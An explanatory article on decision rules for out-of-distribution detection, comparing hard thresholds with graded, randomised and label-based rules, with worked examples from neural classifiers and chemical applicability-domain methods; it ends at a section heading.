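# Hard and soft decision rules for out-of-distribution detection

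## From a score to a flag: the basic ideas

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Detectors usually compute a score for how little an input resembles the training data, then use a decision rule to turn the score into an action, such as withholding the model's answer. A hard rule flags an input if and only if its score passes a fixed threshold. A soft rule is more gradual. It may report a probability, flag the input at random with a stated probability, or treat borderline inputs less severely than extreme ones.

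Researchers sort OOD inputs by what has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shifts from semantic shifts. A covariate shift changes the input but not its correct label, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, so every answer the model can give is wrong. Inputs are also called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they clearly do not.

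Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, not on how it looks. A rare ID input can look odd, and an OOD input can look ordinary. A score is therefore only evidence of origin, and any rule based on scores will make mistakes where the scores of the two groups overlap.

### Why a model answers anyway

Most models have no way to reject an input. A typical classifier ends with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each class's raw score and divides by the sum of the results, so the outputs for the training classes add up to one. A network trained on cats and dogs therefore divides all of its confidence between those two classes, even when the picture shows an airplane. Li and colleagues point out that the network may strongly favor one class if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs in the training pictures. Its training did not reward it for learning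 what distinguishes both animals from aircraft.

Models that predict numbers behave the same way. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, observe that a clinical model may return a routine-looking survival curve or risk score for a patient with little support in the training data.

Early experiments showed that a classifier's stated confidence means little by itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. For typeface characters, the average was 92%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that high confidence is almost unavoidable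 on inputs far enough from the training data for networks that compute piecewise linear functions, a very common kind. They proved this by scaling up an input until the confidence is as high as one likes.

Pixel values are bounded, though, so nobody can scale up an image without limit. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, ran diagnostic tests on common image benchmarks and found that such extrapolation explained less of the failure than overlap did, meaning that the network's last layer represented some OOD images much as it represented training images. Overlap is a harder problem for a decision rule because no threshold can separate two inputs with the same score.

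### The score and the rule

An OOD score is a number that is higher the less an input resembles the training data. In the standard construction, described in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), a scoring function assigns each input a real number, and a decision function returns "OOD" if the number exceeds a threshold and "ID" otherwise. Many papers score resemblance instead, so a low score suggests that the input is OOD. *DAVIS* (2026), for example, accepts an input when its score is at or above the threshold. Multiplying the score by minus one converts either form into the other.

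The score and the rule are worth keeping separate because one can change without the other. *ASAT* (2025) describes a detector whose threshold changes during use as people report which inputs were really OOD, and in one variant the scoring function stays fixed. However, raising a threshold flags fewer ID inputs and also fewer OOD inputs, so moving it reduces one kind of error only as the other rises or, at best, stays the same. Reducing both requires a better score. Lu and Ishwaran work only on the score, and leave calibrating the decision for later work. Their score measures the average distance from a new case to a set of comparable training cases, using only the variables that matter for the prediction. They also point out that if the inputs keep the same distribution and only their relation to the outcome changes, a score computed from inputs cannot detect the change, and no decision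 rule can fix this.

A hard rule is deterministic, so two inputs with the same score always get the same result. An input just past the threshold gets the same flag as one far beyond it. Soft rules differ from hard rules in three ways.

A graded flag is a number between 0 and 1 that the detector reports instead of the yes or no of a hard rule. It may not be a probability, even though it looks like one. Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023), in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers*, convert distance scores into what they call outlier probabilities by modelling the distribution of distances between data points. Their conversion preserves the ranking of the inputs and makes the numbers easier to read. But it uses only distances and doesn't account for the proportion of inputs that will be OOD in use, so a reported 0.7 need not mean that 70% of inputs with that value are OOD.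 A graded flag also only postpones the decision, since a hospital that acts on every value above 0.5 is applying a hard rule.

A randomised flag is a yes-or-no flag that the rule raises with a stated probability. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, describe a rule as a function that gives the probability of accepting each input. A hard rule is the special case where this probability is always 0 or 1. Under some requirements, the best rule is randomised.

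With a graded response, the system might answer clear cases, attach a warning to doubtful ones and refuse the extreme ones, or it might refer the doubtful ones to a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested referral for medical diagnosis, where a model should flag difficult examples for human intervention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the theory of abstention to Chow, who in 1970 assigned a loss to abstaining and had the classifier abstain whenever the expected loss from answering was higher. Franc and colleagues point out that a classifier may abstain because the input is OOD or because it is an ID input too noisy to label.

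### Counting neighbours and comparing labels

One of the simplest scores is the neighbour count, the number of training points within a fixed distance *r* of an input. The usual hard rule flags the input if this count falls below some number *k*. *Fast and Exact Outlier Detection in Metric Spaces* (2021) defines an outlier this way. The idea dates from the late 1990s, when Knorr and Ng defined a point as an outlier if at least a given share of the data lies farther than a given distance from it. With 10,000 training points and a share of 99.95%, their rule flags any input with five or fewer training points within that distance.

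The alternative is to fix *k* and measure the distance from the input to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the training data. Muhr and colleagues credit this version, the *k*-th-neighbour distance, to Ramaswamy and co-workers in 2000. As hard rules, the two versions are the same test, because an input has at least *k* neighbours within *r* exactly when its *k*-th nearest neighbour is no farther than *r*. Both conditions mean that the *k* smallest distances from the input to the training points are all at most *r*.

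Suppose an input's four nearest training points lie at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, and *r* is 1, so three of them are within *r*. If the rule requires at least three neighbours within *r*, it accepts the input, because the third distance, 0.9, is less than 1. If it requires four, it flags the input, because the fourth distance, 1.4, is greater than 1.

The two tests are equivalent only if they treat a distance of exactly *r* the same way and agree on whether an input can count as its own neighbour. The second condition causes confusion. Muhr and colleagues note that the original methods compare each point in a dataset only with the others, whereas common software compares new inputs with the whole training set. If a training point is tested this way, it counts as its own neighbour at distance zero.

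The two differ more when used as scores. A count is a whole number, so many inputs tie, and it depends on choosing *r* well, which Muhr and colleagues regard as a major drawback of the Knorr and Ng definition. A *k*-th-neighbour distance varies continuously, so it ranks inputs finely, and it requires choosing *r* only when a yes-or-no decision is needed.

Label variation measures how much the labels of an input's training neighbours differ. For classes, it is the share of neighbours whose label differs from the majority label. For example, if seven neighbours are cats, two are dogs and one is a fox, label variation is 30%. For numerical labels, it is the standard deviation, so it is much higher for neighbours with values 2, 5 and 8 than for neighbours with values 4.9, 5 and 5.1. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) describes a similar measure, *k*-Disagreeing Neighbours, as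 the percentage of an example's *k* nearest neighbours that do not share the example's own label. Label variation uses the majority label instead because a new input has no label of its own.

A low count of nearby training points and high variation in their labels are different problems. Where classes overlap, an input can have many nearby training points with different labels, which makes its label uncertain without making the input OOD. Li and colleagues make this objection to all detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty about the label. It seems to apply to label variation among neighbours too.

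### Error rates and calibrated probabilities

A yes-or-no rule has two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the rule flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. Each rate is calculated within one group, so neither depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Researchers often用 the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

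AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a classifier is confident on noise. In an early experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave noise an average confidence of 91%, but confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because most real digits scored even higher. The ranking can also fail. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard measure of distance in the network's internal features reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

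A good AUROC does not guarantee a good rule, because a detector in use runs at a single threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, reports that a few detectors do best by every measure on simple anomalies, but that on harder ones the ranking depends on whether detectors are compared by AUROC, false alarm rate at a set threshold, or delay before an alarm.

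An OOD probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so about 30% of the inputs given 30% are OOD. The usual check sorts the reported probabilities into bins and compares each bin's average with the observed frequency. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) does this with 15 bins, but for class predictions on ID test images, where "expected calibration error" is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. A low error on this test is no evidence that OOD flags are reliable, because a model can be right nine times in ten when it gives 90% to a photograph of a familiar class and still give 90% to noise. Testing an OOD probability requires OOD inputs, mixed in at the rate expected in deployment, but developers seldom know that rate, and *ASAT* assumes it is unknown. "Calibrated" also has a weaker meaning. A "calibrated threshold", as in *DAVIS*, is one set to accept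 a chosen share of ID data, normally data held out from training.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented, for a detector that counts training neighbours within *r*. In this example, the distribution of counts is known for both in-distribution and OOD inputs, and 10% of inputs are OOD.

| Neighbours within *r* | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs | ID inputs per 1,000 | OOD inputs per 1,000 | Probability of OOD |
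|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 40% | 18 | 40 | about 69% |
| 1 | 6% | 30% | 54 | 30 | about 36% |
| 2 | 12% | 15% | 108 | 15 | about 12% |
| 3 or more | 80% | 15% | 720 | 15 | about 2% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Of 1,000 inputs, 900 are ID and 100 are OOD. 18 of the ID inputs (2%) and 40 of the OOD inputs (40%) have no neighbours, so 40 of the 58 inputs without neighbours (69%) are OOD. In terms of odds, an input starts with odds of 1 to 9 of being OOD. A count of zero is twenty times as frequent among OOD inputs as among ID inputs, so it raises the odds to 20 to 9.

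A hard rule that flags inputs with fewer than two neighbours has a false alarm rate of 8% and a miss rate of 30%. Requiring only one neighbour changes the false alarm rate to 2% and the miss rate to 60%, and requiring three changes them to 20% and 15%. The AUROC is 87% if all counts of three or more tie. Because ID inputs far outnumber OOD inputs, the two-neighbour rule raises 72 false alarms for every 70 correct flags, despite its 8% false alarm rate.

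That rule also gives the same flag to an input with no neighbours and an input with one, although the first is almost twice as likely to be OOD. A graded flag would report the two probabilities, 69% and 36%. A graded response might refuse to answer in the first case and send the second to a person, who would then see 84 of every 1,000 inputs, 30 of them OOD. An operator who wants a false alarm rate of exactly 5% can't get it from any threshold on the count, because the available rates jump from 2% to 8%. A randomised flag can achieve it by flagging every input with no neighbours and half of those with one, chosen by coin toss, which gives a miss rate of 45%.

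The probabilities hold only for the stated mix of inputs. If OOD inputs make up 1% of the total, the four figures drop to about 17%, 5%, 1% and 0.2%. The hard rule's false alarm and miss rates do not change, but only about 8% of its alarms are now correct. Whether it should still raise them depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is four times as harmful, it is better to flag an input whenever its probability of being OOD exceeds 20%. That means flagging counts of zero and one when 10% of inputs are OOD, but flagging nothing when 1% are. A fixed count limit cannot make that adjustment by itself.

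### Terms with two meanings

Papers on image classifiers usually report "FPR95", the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, rather than false alarms and misses. Most of them call ID the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. *In or Out?* (2023) sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and defines the FPR as the fraction of OOD inputs that are also accepted. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same convention. The "false positive rate" in these papers is therefore the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

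Other authors treat OOD as the positive class, as one would expect for an OOD detector, and this reverses the meaning of FPR@95. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the threshold is set to flag 95% of anomalous scores, and the FPR is the share of clean scores that are also flagged. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports this quantity as FNR@95 and notes that an earlier paper by Hendrycks and co-workers called it FPR@95. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two conventions without explanation.

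In the invented example, with ties broken at random, the first convention gives an FPR95 of 45% and the second gives about 73%. The second figure is higher because catching 95% of OOD inputs means flagging two-thirds of all inputs that have three or more neighbours. The choice of convention doesn't affect AUROC, which stays the same if you swap the classes and reverse the sign of the score.

Some papers also use "hard" and "soft" to describe how difficult inputs are to reject. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, subtract the average resemblance score of a set of OOD images from the average for ID images. They call the OOD set soft if the gap is at least some chosen margin and hard if it is at most that margin. These labels don't describe the decision rule, since their detector applies the same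 hard rule, a single threshold on a score, to both kinds of OOD images. They also use a "soft FPR", a smoothed version of the false positive rate that lets them train a network by gradient methods.

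## Counting similar molecules in chemical prediction

Toxicologists and drug designers often predict a molecule's properties instead of measuring them, because measurement takes time, money and sometimes animals. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts these properties from descriptors, which are numbers that describe the molecule's structure, such as how many aromatic rings it has. With one axis per descriptor, each molecule is a point in space, and similar molecules lie close together. The model gives a prediction for any point, even one far from every molecule in its training data.

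Chemists call the region where they can rely on a model's predictions its "applicability domain". Judging a molecule to be outside this domain amounts to flagging it as OOD. Regulators care about the domain because a wrong prediction of "harmless" could let a dangerous substance through. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) explains that European chemicals law encourages QSAR predictions as an alternative to animal tests when experimental data are lacking, but only from strictly validated models. The OECD's five validation principles of 2004 include a defined domain of applicability. There was no agreed way to draw the domain's boundary, so Sahigara and colleagues proposed a method.

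### A threshold for each training molecule

The older nearest-neighbour method computes each training molecule's average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours and takes a high percentile of those averages, such as the 95th, as a single threshold for all new molecules. Sahigara and colleagues give every training molecule its own threshold instead:

1. For each training molecule, compute the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours in the training set.
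2. From these averages, compute a reference value, Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles. Box plots use the same formula to mark outliers.
3. For each training molecule, find the other training molecules that lie within the reference value. Their average distance is its threshold. If there are none, use the smallest threshold in the training set.
4. Accept a new molecule if its distance to at least one training molecule is no greater than that training molecule's threshold. Otherwise, flag it.

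In an invented example with one descriptor, five training molecules and *k* = 2, the averages in ascending order are 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 7.5. With the second and fourth as the quartiles, the reference value is 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.25.

| Training molecule's descriptor | Average distance to two nearest | Distances within 2.25 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |
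| 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none | 1.33 |

A new molecule at 1.5 meets four thresholds, and one at 4 meets only the threshold of the molecule at 3. A new molecule at 6 meets none, so the rule flags it. The rule accepts a new molecule at 9 because it meets the threshold of the isolated molecule at 10. Isolated training molecules therefore still extend the domain, but only slightly, as intended.

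The decision is a hard rule because it depends only on whether a molecule meets at least one threshold. Sahigara and colleagues also report how many thresholds the molecule meets, as a measure of reliability. A higher count means the molecule lies in a more densely populated region, but a count of one or two depends heavily on which molecules happened to be in the training set.

The method still needs a value for *k*. Small values give small thresholds and a tight domain. To choose one, Sahigara and colleagues split the training data at random 1,000 times, held out 20% each time, and looked for a value beyond which the share of accepted molecules changed little. All the held-out molecules are ID, so this procedure measures false alarms but not missed OOD molecules. Sahigara and colleagues avoided larger values of *k* to avoid expanding the domain needlessly, which is a matter of judgement.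 They also report, from unpublished analyses, that the results hardly depend on *k* unless it is very small, and suggest the cube root of the number of training molecules as a default. For the 378 training molecules in their case study, that would be about 7, but they used 15.

### Errors inside and outside the domain

In the case study, a neural network uses five descriptors to predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living things. The rule excluded four of the 95 test molecules (4%). Sahigara and colleagues measure accuracy by Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for a model that always predicts the training average. Excluding the four molecules raised Q² from 0.797 to 0.803. From these figures, the root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) works out to about 0.8 for the excluded molecules and 0.59 for the rest. The excluded predictions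 were therefore worse on average, but there were only four of them, and one had a much larger error than the other three.

The rule excluded only one of the six test molecules with errors of more than two standardised units, a common warning level, so the other five bad predictions were inside the domain. Sahigara and colleagues ran twelve other rules on the same molecules. The table compares some of them, and its last column comes from matching the list of excluded molecules against the six large errors.

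| Rule | Molecules excluded, of 95 | Q² of the rest | Large errors excluded, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0.797 | 0 |
| Individual thresholds, *k* = 15 | 4 | 0.803 | 1 |
| Single threshold on average distance, *k* = 5 | 8 | 0.797 | 1 |
| Range of each descriptor | 0 | 0.797 | 0 |
| Smallest convex region around the training data | 22 | 0.789 | 2 |
| Density estimate with optimised smoothing | 29 | 0.831 | 4 |

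The density estimate caught the most large errors but excluded almost a third of the molecules. The convex region excluded nearly as many, and predictions were slightly worse for the remaining molecules than for the full set. All of these rules test how unusual a molecule is, but a model can predict ordinary molecules badly and unusual ones well. In the case study, errors tended to be smaller for molecules that met more thresholds, yet the model predicted some molecules with very low counts almost exactly.

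A larger test gives the method even less support. Ay-Albrecht, Todorov and colleagues (2026), in *A new high-accuracy QSAR model based on ultra-curated data*, used individual thresholds with *k* = 3 for a model that predicts whether a chemical acts on thyroid hormone receptors. Of 1,812 test molecules, 111 (6%) fell outside the domain, but all 12 molecules that the model misclassified were inside it. A rule that excluded 6% of molecules at random would also miss all 12 errors nearly half the time, so 12 errors are too few to distinguish a moderately useful rule from a useless one.

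Ay-Albrecht and colleagues added a check that uses up to three similar training molecules and also compares their labels. It rejected 184 of the remaining molecules, including 7 of the 12 with wrong predictions. The predictions for the other 177 were correct. Together, the two checks exclude 16% of the test set.

### How the constants move the boundary

A simpler hard rule sets the threshold at the mean of some set of training distances plus *Z* standard deviations. It flags a molecule if its nearest training molecule is farther away than this threshold. This is the neighbour count rule with a minimum of one neighbour and a radius computed from the data.

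*Z* is often set to 0.5, but the chemistry doesn't require that value. If a new molecule's nearest-neighbour distance were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, the rule would flag 31% of ID molecules at *Z* = 0.5, 16% at *Z* = 1 and 2% at *Z* = 2. Real distances may not be normal, so the actual shares will differ, but a small change in *Z* can move many molecules across the boundary.

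The threshold also depends on which distances are used to calculate it. Neves, Braga and colleagues (2020) searched for malaria drugs in *Deep Learning-driven research for drug discovery*. They used the distances from training molecules to their *k* nearest neighbours and set *Z*, which they call an arbitrary parameter, to 0.5. For their eight models that give yes-or-no predictions, between 77% and 87% of test molecules fell inside the domain. Varsou, Tsoumanis and colleagues (2026), in *From QSAR to deep learning*, also set *Z* to 0.5, for a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. They computed the distances between all pairs of training molecules, discarded those above the average, and took the mean and standard deviation of the rest. This normally gives a much larger threshold, because most pairs of molecules are not close neighbours, and 99.4% of their test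 molecules fell inside the domain. The two studies also used different molecules and descriptors, so the calculation may not explain all of the difference in these percentages.

A strict boundary is better suited to screening many molecules than to assessing one particular chemical. Neves and colleagues started with 486,115 purchasable compounds and needed only a handful to test in the laboratory, so wrongly excluding a promising molecule mattered little. A company that needs a prediction for one particular chemical may have to run an experiment if the rule excludes that chemical.

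Varsou and colleagues use a minimum-count rule for another of their models. The rule uses Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. A molecule is inside the domain if its similarity to at least nine training molecules is 0.123 or more. Nine is the number of neighbours the model uses for its predictions, and 0.123 is the 75th percentile of the similarities between training molecules. Under this rule, 98.8% of test molecules were inside the domain.

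This cutoff does not seem strict when combined with a minimum of nine. A quarter of all training pairs reach the 75th percentile by definition, so an average training molecule has about 930 others above the cutoff. Varsou and colleagues call the cutoff rather strict, though they acknowledge that users could choose other values for both constants. The second check in the thyroid study is much stricter about similarity. It rejects any molecule that has no training molecule above 0.7, and 125 of the 1,701 molecules that reached it (7%) failed for that reason. However, that study describes molecules by different features, so the two cutoffs are not quite on the same scale.

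The mutagenicity study also shows that a permissive domain excludes few errors. The model with the minimum-count rule was right for 80% of its 1,088 test molecules and wrong for about 215. The rule excluded about 13 molecules, so at least 200 errors were inside the domain. Some of these errors may come from the laboratory data, since different laboratories get the same result from the bacterial test only about 85% of the time. A measure of distance from the training data cannot detect errors of that kind.

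Varsou and colleagues combine the two hard rules into a graded label for a prediction's reliability: "high" if the molecule is inside both domains, "moderate" if it is inside one and "low" if it is inside neither. The two rules together excluded at most 2% of the test molecules, so at least 98% must have been labelled "high". The combined prediction of their three models was right for 83% of all test molecules. Even if it was wrong for every excluded molecule, "high" predictions were right only about 84% of the time.

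### A score that falls from 1 to 0

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Transthyretin-Binding Activity* (2026) uses a graded score instead of a single boundary. Its model predicts how strongly a molecule binds to transthyretin, a blood protein that can break apart and form harmful deposits. Iwashita and Uesawa trained the model on 1,211 compounds and tested it on 300.

Their score starts from the distances *d*₁ to *d*₅ between a molecule and its five nearest training neighbours:

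*s* = log[(*d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ × *d*₄ × *d*₅)^(1/5)]

The quantity in square brackets is the geometric mean of the distances, which is less sensitive than an ordinary average to a single distant neighbour. For distances of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 32, the ordinary average is 8 and the geometric mean is about 3.5. However, the geometric mean is more sensitive to a single very close neighbour. If one distance is zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the molecule gets the best possible score, however far away the other four neighbours are. This could happen with molecules that differ only in their three-dimensional arrangement, because the model's descriptors don't encode it.

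Iwashita and Uesawa then compute *s* for every training molecule and find the interval that contains 95% of the values. A new molecule scores 1 if its *s* is below the lower limit *L*, and 0 if it is above the upper limit *U*. Between the limits, they rescale *s* so that the score falls from 1 to 0 as *s* increases. If the scaling is linear, the score is (*U* − *s*) / (*U* − *L*). The score measures resemblance, so low values suggest that a molecule is OOD.

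Of the 300 test molecules, 8 scored 1 and 5 scored 0. If 2.5% of training molecules lie beyond each limit, 7 or 8 of 300 similar test molecules should too, so both counts are about what we would expect for in-distribution molecules. The upper limit therefore acts like a hard rule with a false alarm rate of about 2.5%.

The score does contain some information about errors. Dropping the five molecules that scored 0 reduced the RMSE from 21.3 to 20.8 percentage points of binding activity. For five molecules to have that effect, their RMSE must have been about 42, twice that of the others. As Iwashita and Uesawa raised the cutoff further, the RMSE generally continued to fall, but it became unstable at cutoffs near 1, where very few molecules remained. They count every molecule that scores above 0 as inside the domain.

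Their main purpose was to find food compounds that might bind to the protein, and for this they required a score of at least 0.4. They chose this cutoff using 78 compounds from earlier experiments on preventing the deposits. At 0.4, the rank correlation between predicted binding and measured prevention was 0.621, compared with 0.602 for all 78 compounds. The linear correlation, however, was higher at a cutoff of 0.55. The gain at 0.4 is small and may be partly luck, because they used the same compounds to choose the cutoff and to measure the gain. They therefore used the graded score in two hard rules with different cutoffs.

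The food compounds differed much more from the training data than the test set did. Of the 934 compounds, 171 (18%) scored 0, compared with under 2% of test molecules. An OOD score should detect this kind of difference, but a score of 0 does not show how accurate the predictions were for those 171 compounds.

Like the outlier probabilities of Muhr and colleagues, a score on this scale is calculated entirely from distances and does not account for how common OOD molecules are in use, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% probability of being ID. About 2.5% of ID molecules score 0 by design, so a score of 0 does not mean that a molecule is certainly OOD.

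Scores between 0 and 1 also depend on the choice to use a logarithm. Suppose the lower and upper limits are geometric mean distances of 1 and 100. A molecule with a geometric mean of 10 is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale and scores 0.5, but it would score 0.91 on a plain distance scale. Both versions rank all molecules in the same order and give 0 to the same ones, so we cannot tell from the ranking or from errors at the extremes which middle value is right. It is also unclear what event the score would be the probability of, since being OOD and having a bad prediction are different events.

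### From a fixed radius to local density

The minimum-count rule has the same form as Knorr and Ng's outlier definition, with similarity in place of distance and a fixed count in place of a fixed share of the data. The mutagenicity study flags a molecule if eight or fewer of the 3,723 training molecules are sufficiently similar to it, which means that at least about 99.8% of them are not. The fixed count becomes easier to meet as the training set grows. With ten times as many training molecules, a molecule would still need only nine similar ones to avoid being flagged, whereas the fixed share would require about 80.

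Both versions use the same radius everywhere, so they work poorly when some regions of the training data are much denser than others. Suppose that training molecules in a well-studied chemical family are typically 0.1 from their nearest neighbour, while those in a less studied family are typically 1 apart. A rule that requires one neighbour within 0.5 would flag most ordinary members of the less studied family. It would also accept a molecule 0.4 away from the well-studied family, four times the usual distance there. Increasing the radius to 1.2 would stop most of the false alarms, but the rule would then accept molecules at up to twelve times the usual distance from the well-studied family.

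Individual thresholds seem to adapt only partly to local density, although Sahigara and colleagues list this adaptation among the method's strengths. Each threshold is the average of a molecule's distances to the neighbours within a reference value, which is the same for the whole training set. If the neighbours are spread evenly around it out to that distance, their average distance is about the same whether there are twenty or two thousand. With five descriptors, it is about five-sixths of the reference value. Thresholds shrink in clusters tighter than the reference value, which helps near dense families. But they cannot exceed the reference value in sparse regions, and the most isolated molecules get the smallest threshold.

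Local Outlier Probabilities, which Kriegel and co-workers introduced in 2009, account for density more directly by comparing each point with its neighbours. The method computes a point's spread, the root mean square distance to its *k* nearest neighbours. It then divides this by the average spread of those neighbours and subtracts one to get the point's excess. The excess is 1 for a point with a spread of 2 whose neighbours average 1, and also for a point with a spread of 0.2 whose neighbours average 0.1. Both points are twice as far from their neighbours as is normal in their region, although a fixed radius would treat them very differently.

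To turn the excess into a number between 0 and 1, the method divides it by λ times the root mean square excess over the whole dataset, where λ is a constant that the user chooses. The output is the share of a normal distribution that lies within that many standard deviations of its mean, with negative excesses set to 0. If the root mean square excess is 0.5, a point with an excess of 1 gets about 95% for λ = 1, 68% for λ = 2 and 50% for λ = 3. Because the user's choice of λ changes these percentages but not the ranking of the points, the output is a graded flag, despite the method's name.

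## Flagging by disagreement among labels or predictions

Distance and density rules ignore the labels of the training points, so they accept a new molecule with many close neighbours even if the neighbours' labels conflict. Labels can conflict in this way near what chemists call an activity cliff, where a small change in structure causes an abrupt change in activity.

Suppose two new molecules each have four training neighbours within *r*. Each neighbour's label gives its potency on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten.

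| New molecule | Neighbours' labels | Average label | Label variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.07 |
| B | 4.0, 4.0, 8.0, 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Both molecules pass a hard rule that requires three neighbours, and a model that averages the neighbours' labels predicts 6.0 for both. The prediction is probably close for A, but each of B's neighbours is either a hundred times more potent than the prediction or a hundred times less. A second hard rule, with a limit of 1 on label variation, would flag B and accept A. The second check in the thyroid study also compared neighbours' labels and caught errors that the distance thresholds had missed.

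Label variation works only alongside a count or a distance. An input with a single neighbour within *r* always has a label variation of zero. If the rule instead uses the *k* nearest neighbours at any distance, they may all share a label even though the input resembles none of them.

### Smaller radii around unreliable molecules

Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability*, combined the two kinds of evidence. Their method, the reliability-density neighbourhood, starts from the individual thresholds of Sahigara and colleagues and shrinks them around training molecules that a model predicts badly. For a yes-or-no property, it works like this:

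1. Compute each training molecule's threshold from the distances to its neighbours, as Sahigara and colleagues do. This step accounts for density.
2. Train ten decision trees, each on a different random sample of the training data. For each training molecule, take the standard deviation of the ten predicted probabilities. A low value means high precision.
3. Find the share of the ten trees that predict the molecule's measured class. A low share means bias, because the trees tend to make the same mistake.
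4. Multiply the threshold by (1 − standard deviation) × (share of correct trees).
5. Accept a new molecule if it lies within the reduced threshold of at least one training molecule.

With a standard deviation of 0.01 and 99% of predictions correct, the multiplier is 0.98, so the threshold shrinks by 2%. For the opposite case, Aniceto and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.7 and 35% correct, which shrinks the threshold by 89.5%. That case can't occur with ten trees, because ten probabilities can't have a standard deviation above about 0.53. Variation among the trees can therefore do little more than halve a threshold, but bias can reduce it to zero, so a training molecule that all ten trees get wrong covers no space.

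One weakness seems to be that each tree was trained on many of the molecules used to evaluate it. Trees usually do well on their own training data, so some thresholds are probably too loose.

Aniceto and colleagues repeated the calculation with *k* rising from 1 to 65, so that the domain grew, and noted when each new molecule entered it. Early entry suggests a reliable prediction. They don't recommend a single boundary, so users can stop at whatever error rate they are willing to accept. To slow the growth at first, they used a third of each threshold up to *k* = 30 and half up to *k* = 40, which they call an arbitrary setting. They also tried requiring a new molecule to fall within the thresholds of 2 to 30 training molecules instead of one, and found no benefit.

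The choice of descriptors mattered too. With the original thresholds and the prediction model's own descriptors, even the smallest domain contained 91.8% of the validation molecules, and accuracy inside it (68.5%) was slightly lower than for the whole set (69.1%). The study switched to the 20 descriptors that best separated the two classes among neighbouring molecules.

They then compared their method with the original thresholds, the standard deviation of the trees' predictions alone, and a density estimate. For each method, they plotted accuracy inside the domain as the domain grew, using two separate test sets. Accuracy should fall steadily in both. Each step in the domain's growth gets a penalty of 1 if accuracy falls in both sets, and up to 16 if it rises in both. The final score is roughly the average penalty per molecule added, with a small extra penalty when the two sets differ in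 accuracy, so a score near 1 is close to ideal.

| Property predicted | Reliability-density neighbourhood | Standard deviation alone | Original thresholds | Density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport by P-glycoprotein | 4.40 | 2.79 | 6.82 | 8.14 |
| Mutagenicity | 1.29 | 1.92 | 4.48 | 9.26 |
| Inhibition of CYP450 enzymes | 1.01 | 2.85 | 7.84 | 13.00 |

The new method did best on two of the three properties. Aniceto and colleagues developed it on the P-glycoprotein data, where it came second, so they did not tune it to the two datasets where it won. However, the score depends almost entirely on whether accuracy rises or falls, not on how far. A method whose accuracy drops from 81% to 80% as the domain grows scores about as well as one whose accuracy drops from 99% to 80%, although the second is far more useful. The table therefore shows which methods behave consistently, but not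 how many errors each would catch.

The bias term helps catch predictions that agree but are wrong. For pemirolast, an allergy drug, the ten trees gave almost identical wrong predictions, with a standard deviation of only 0.028. A rule based only on agreement would have accepted this prediction among the first, but the reliability-density neighbourhood admitted pemirolast only once the domain had grown to include about 70% of the data. Aniceto and colleagues picked this molecule as an illustration, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

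### Counting disagreeing neighbours inside a network

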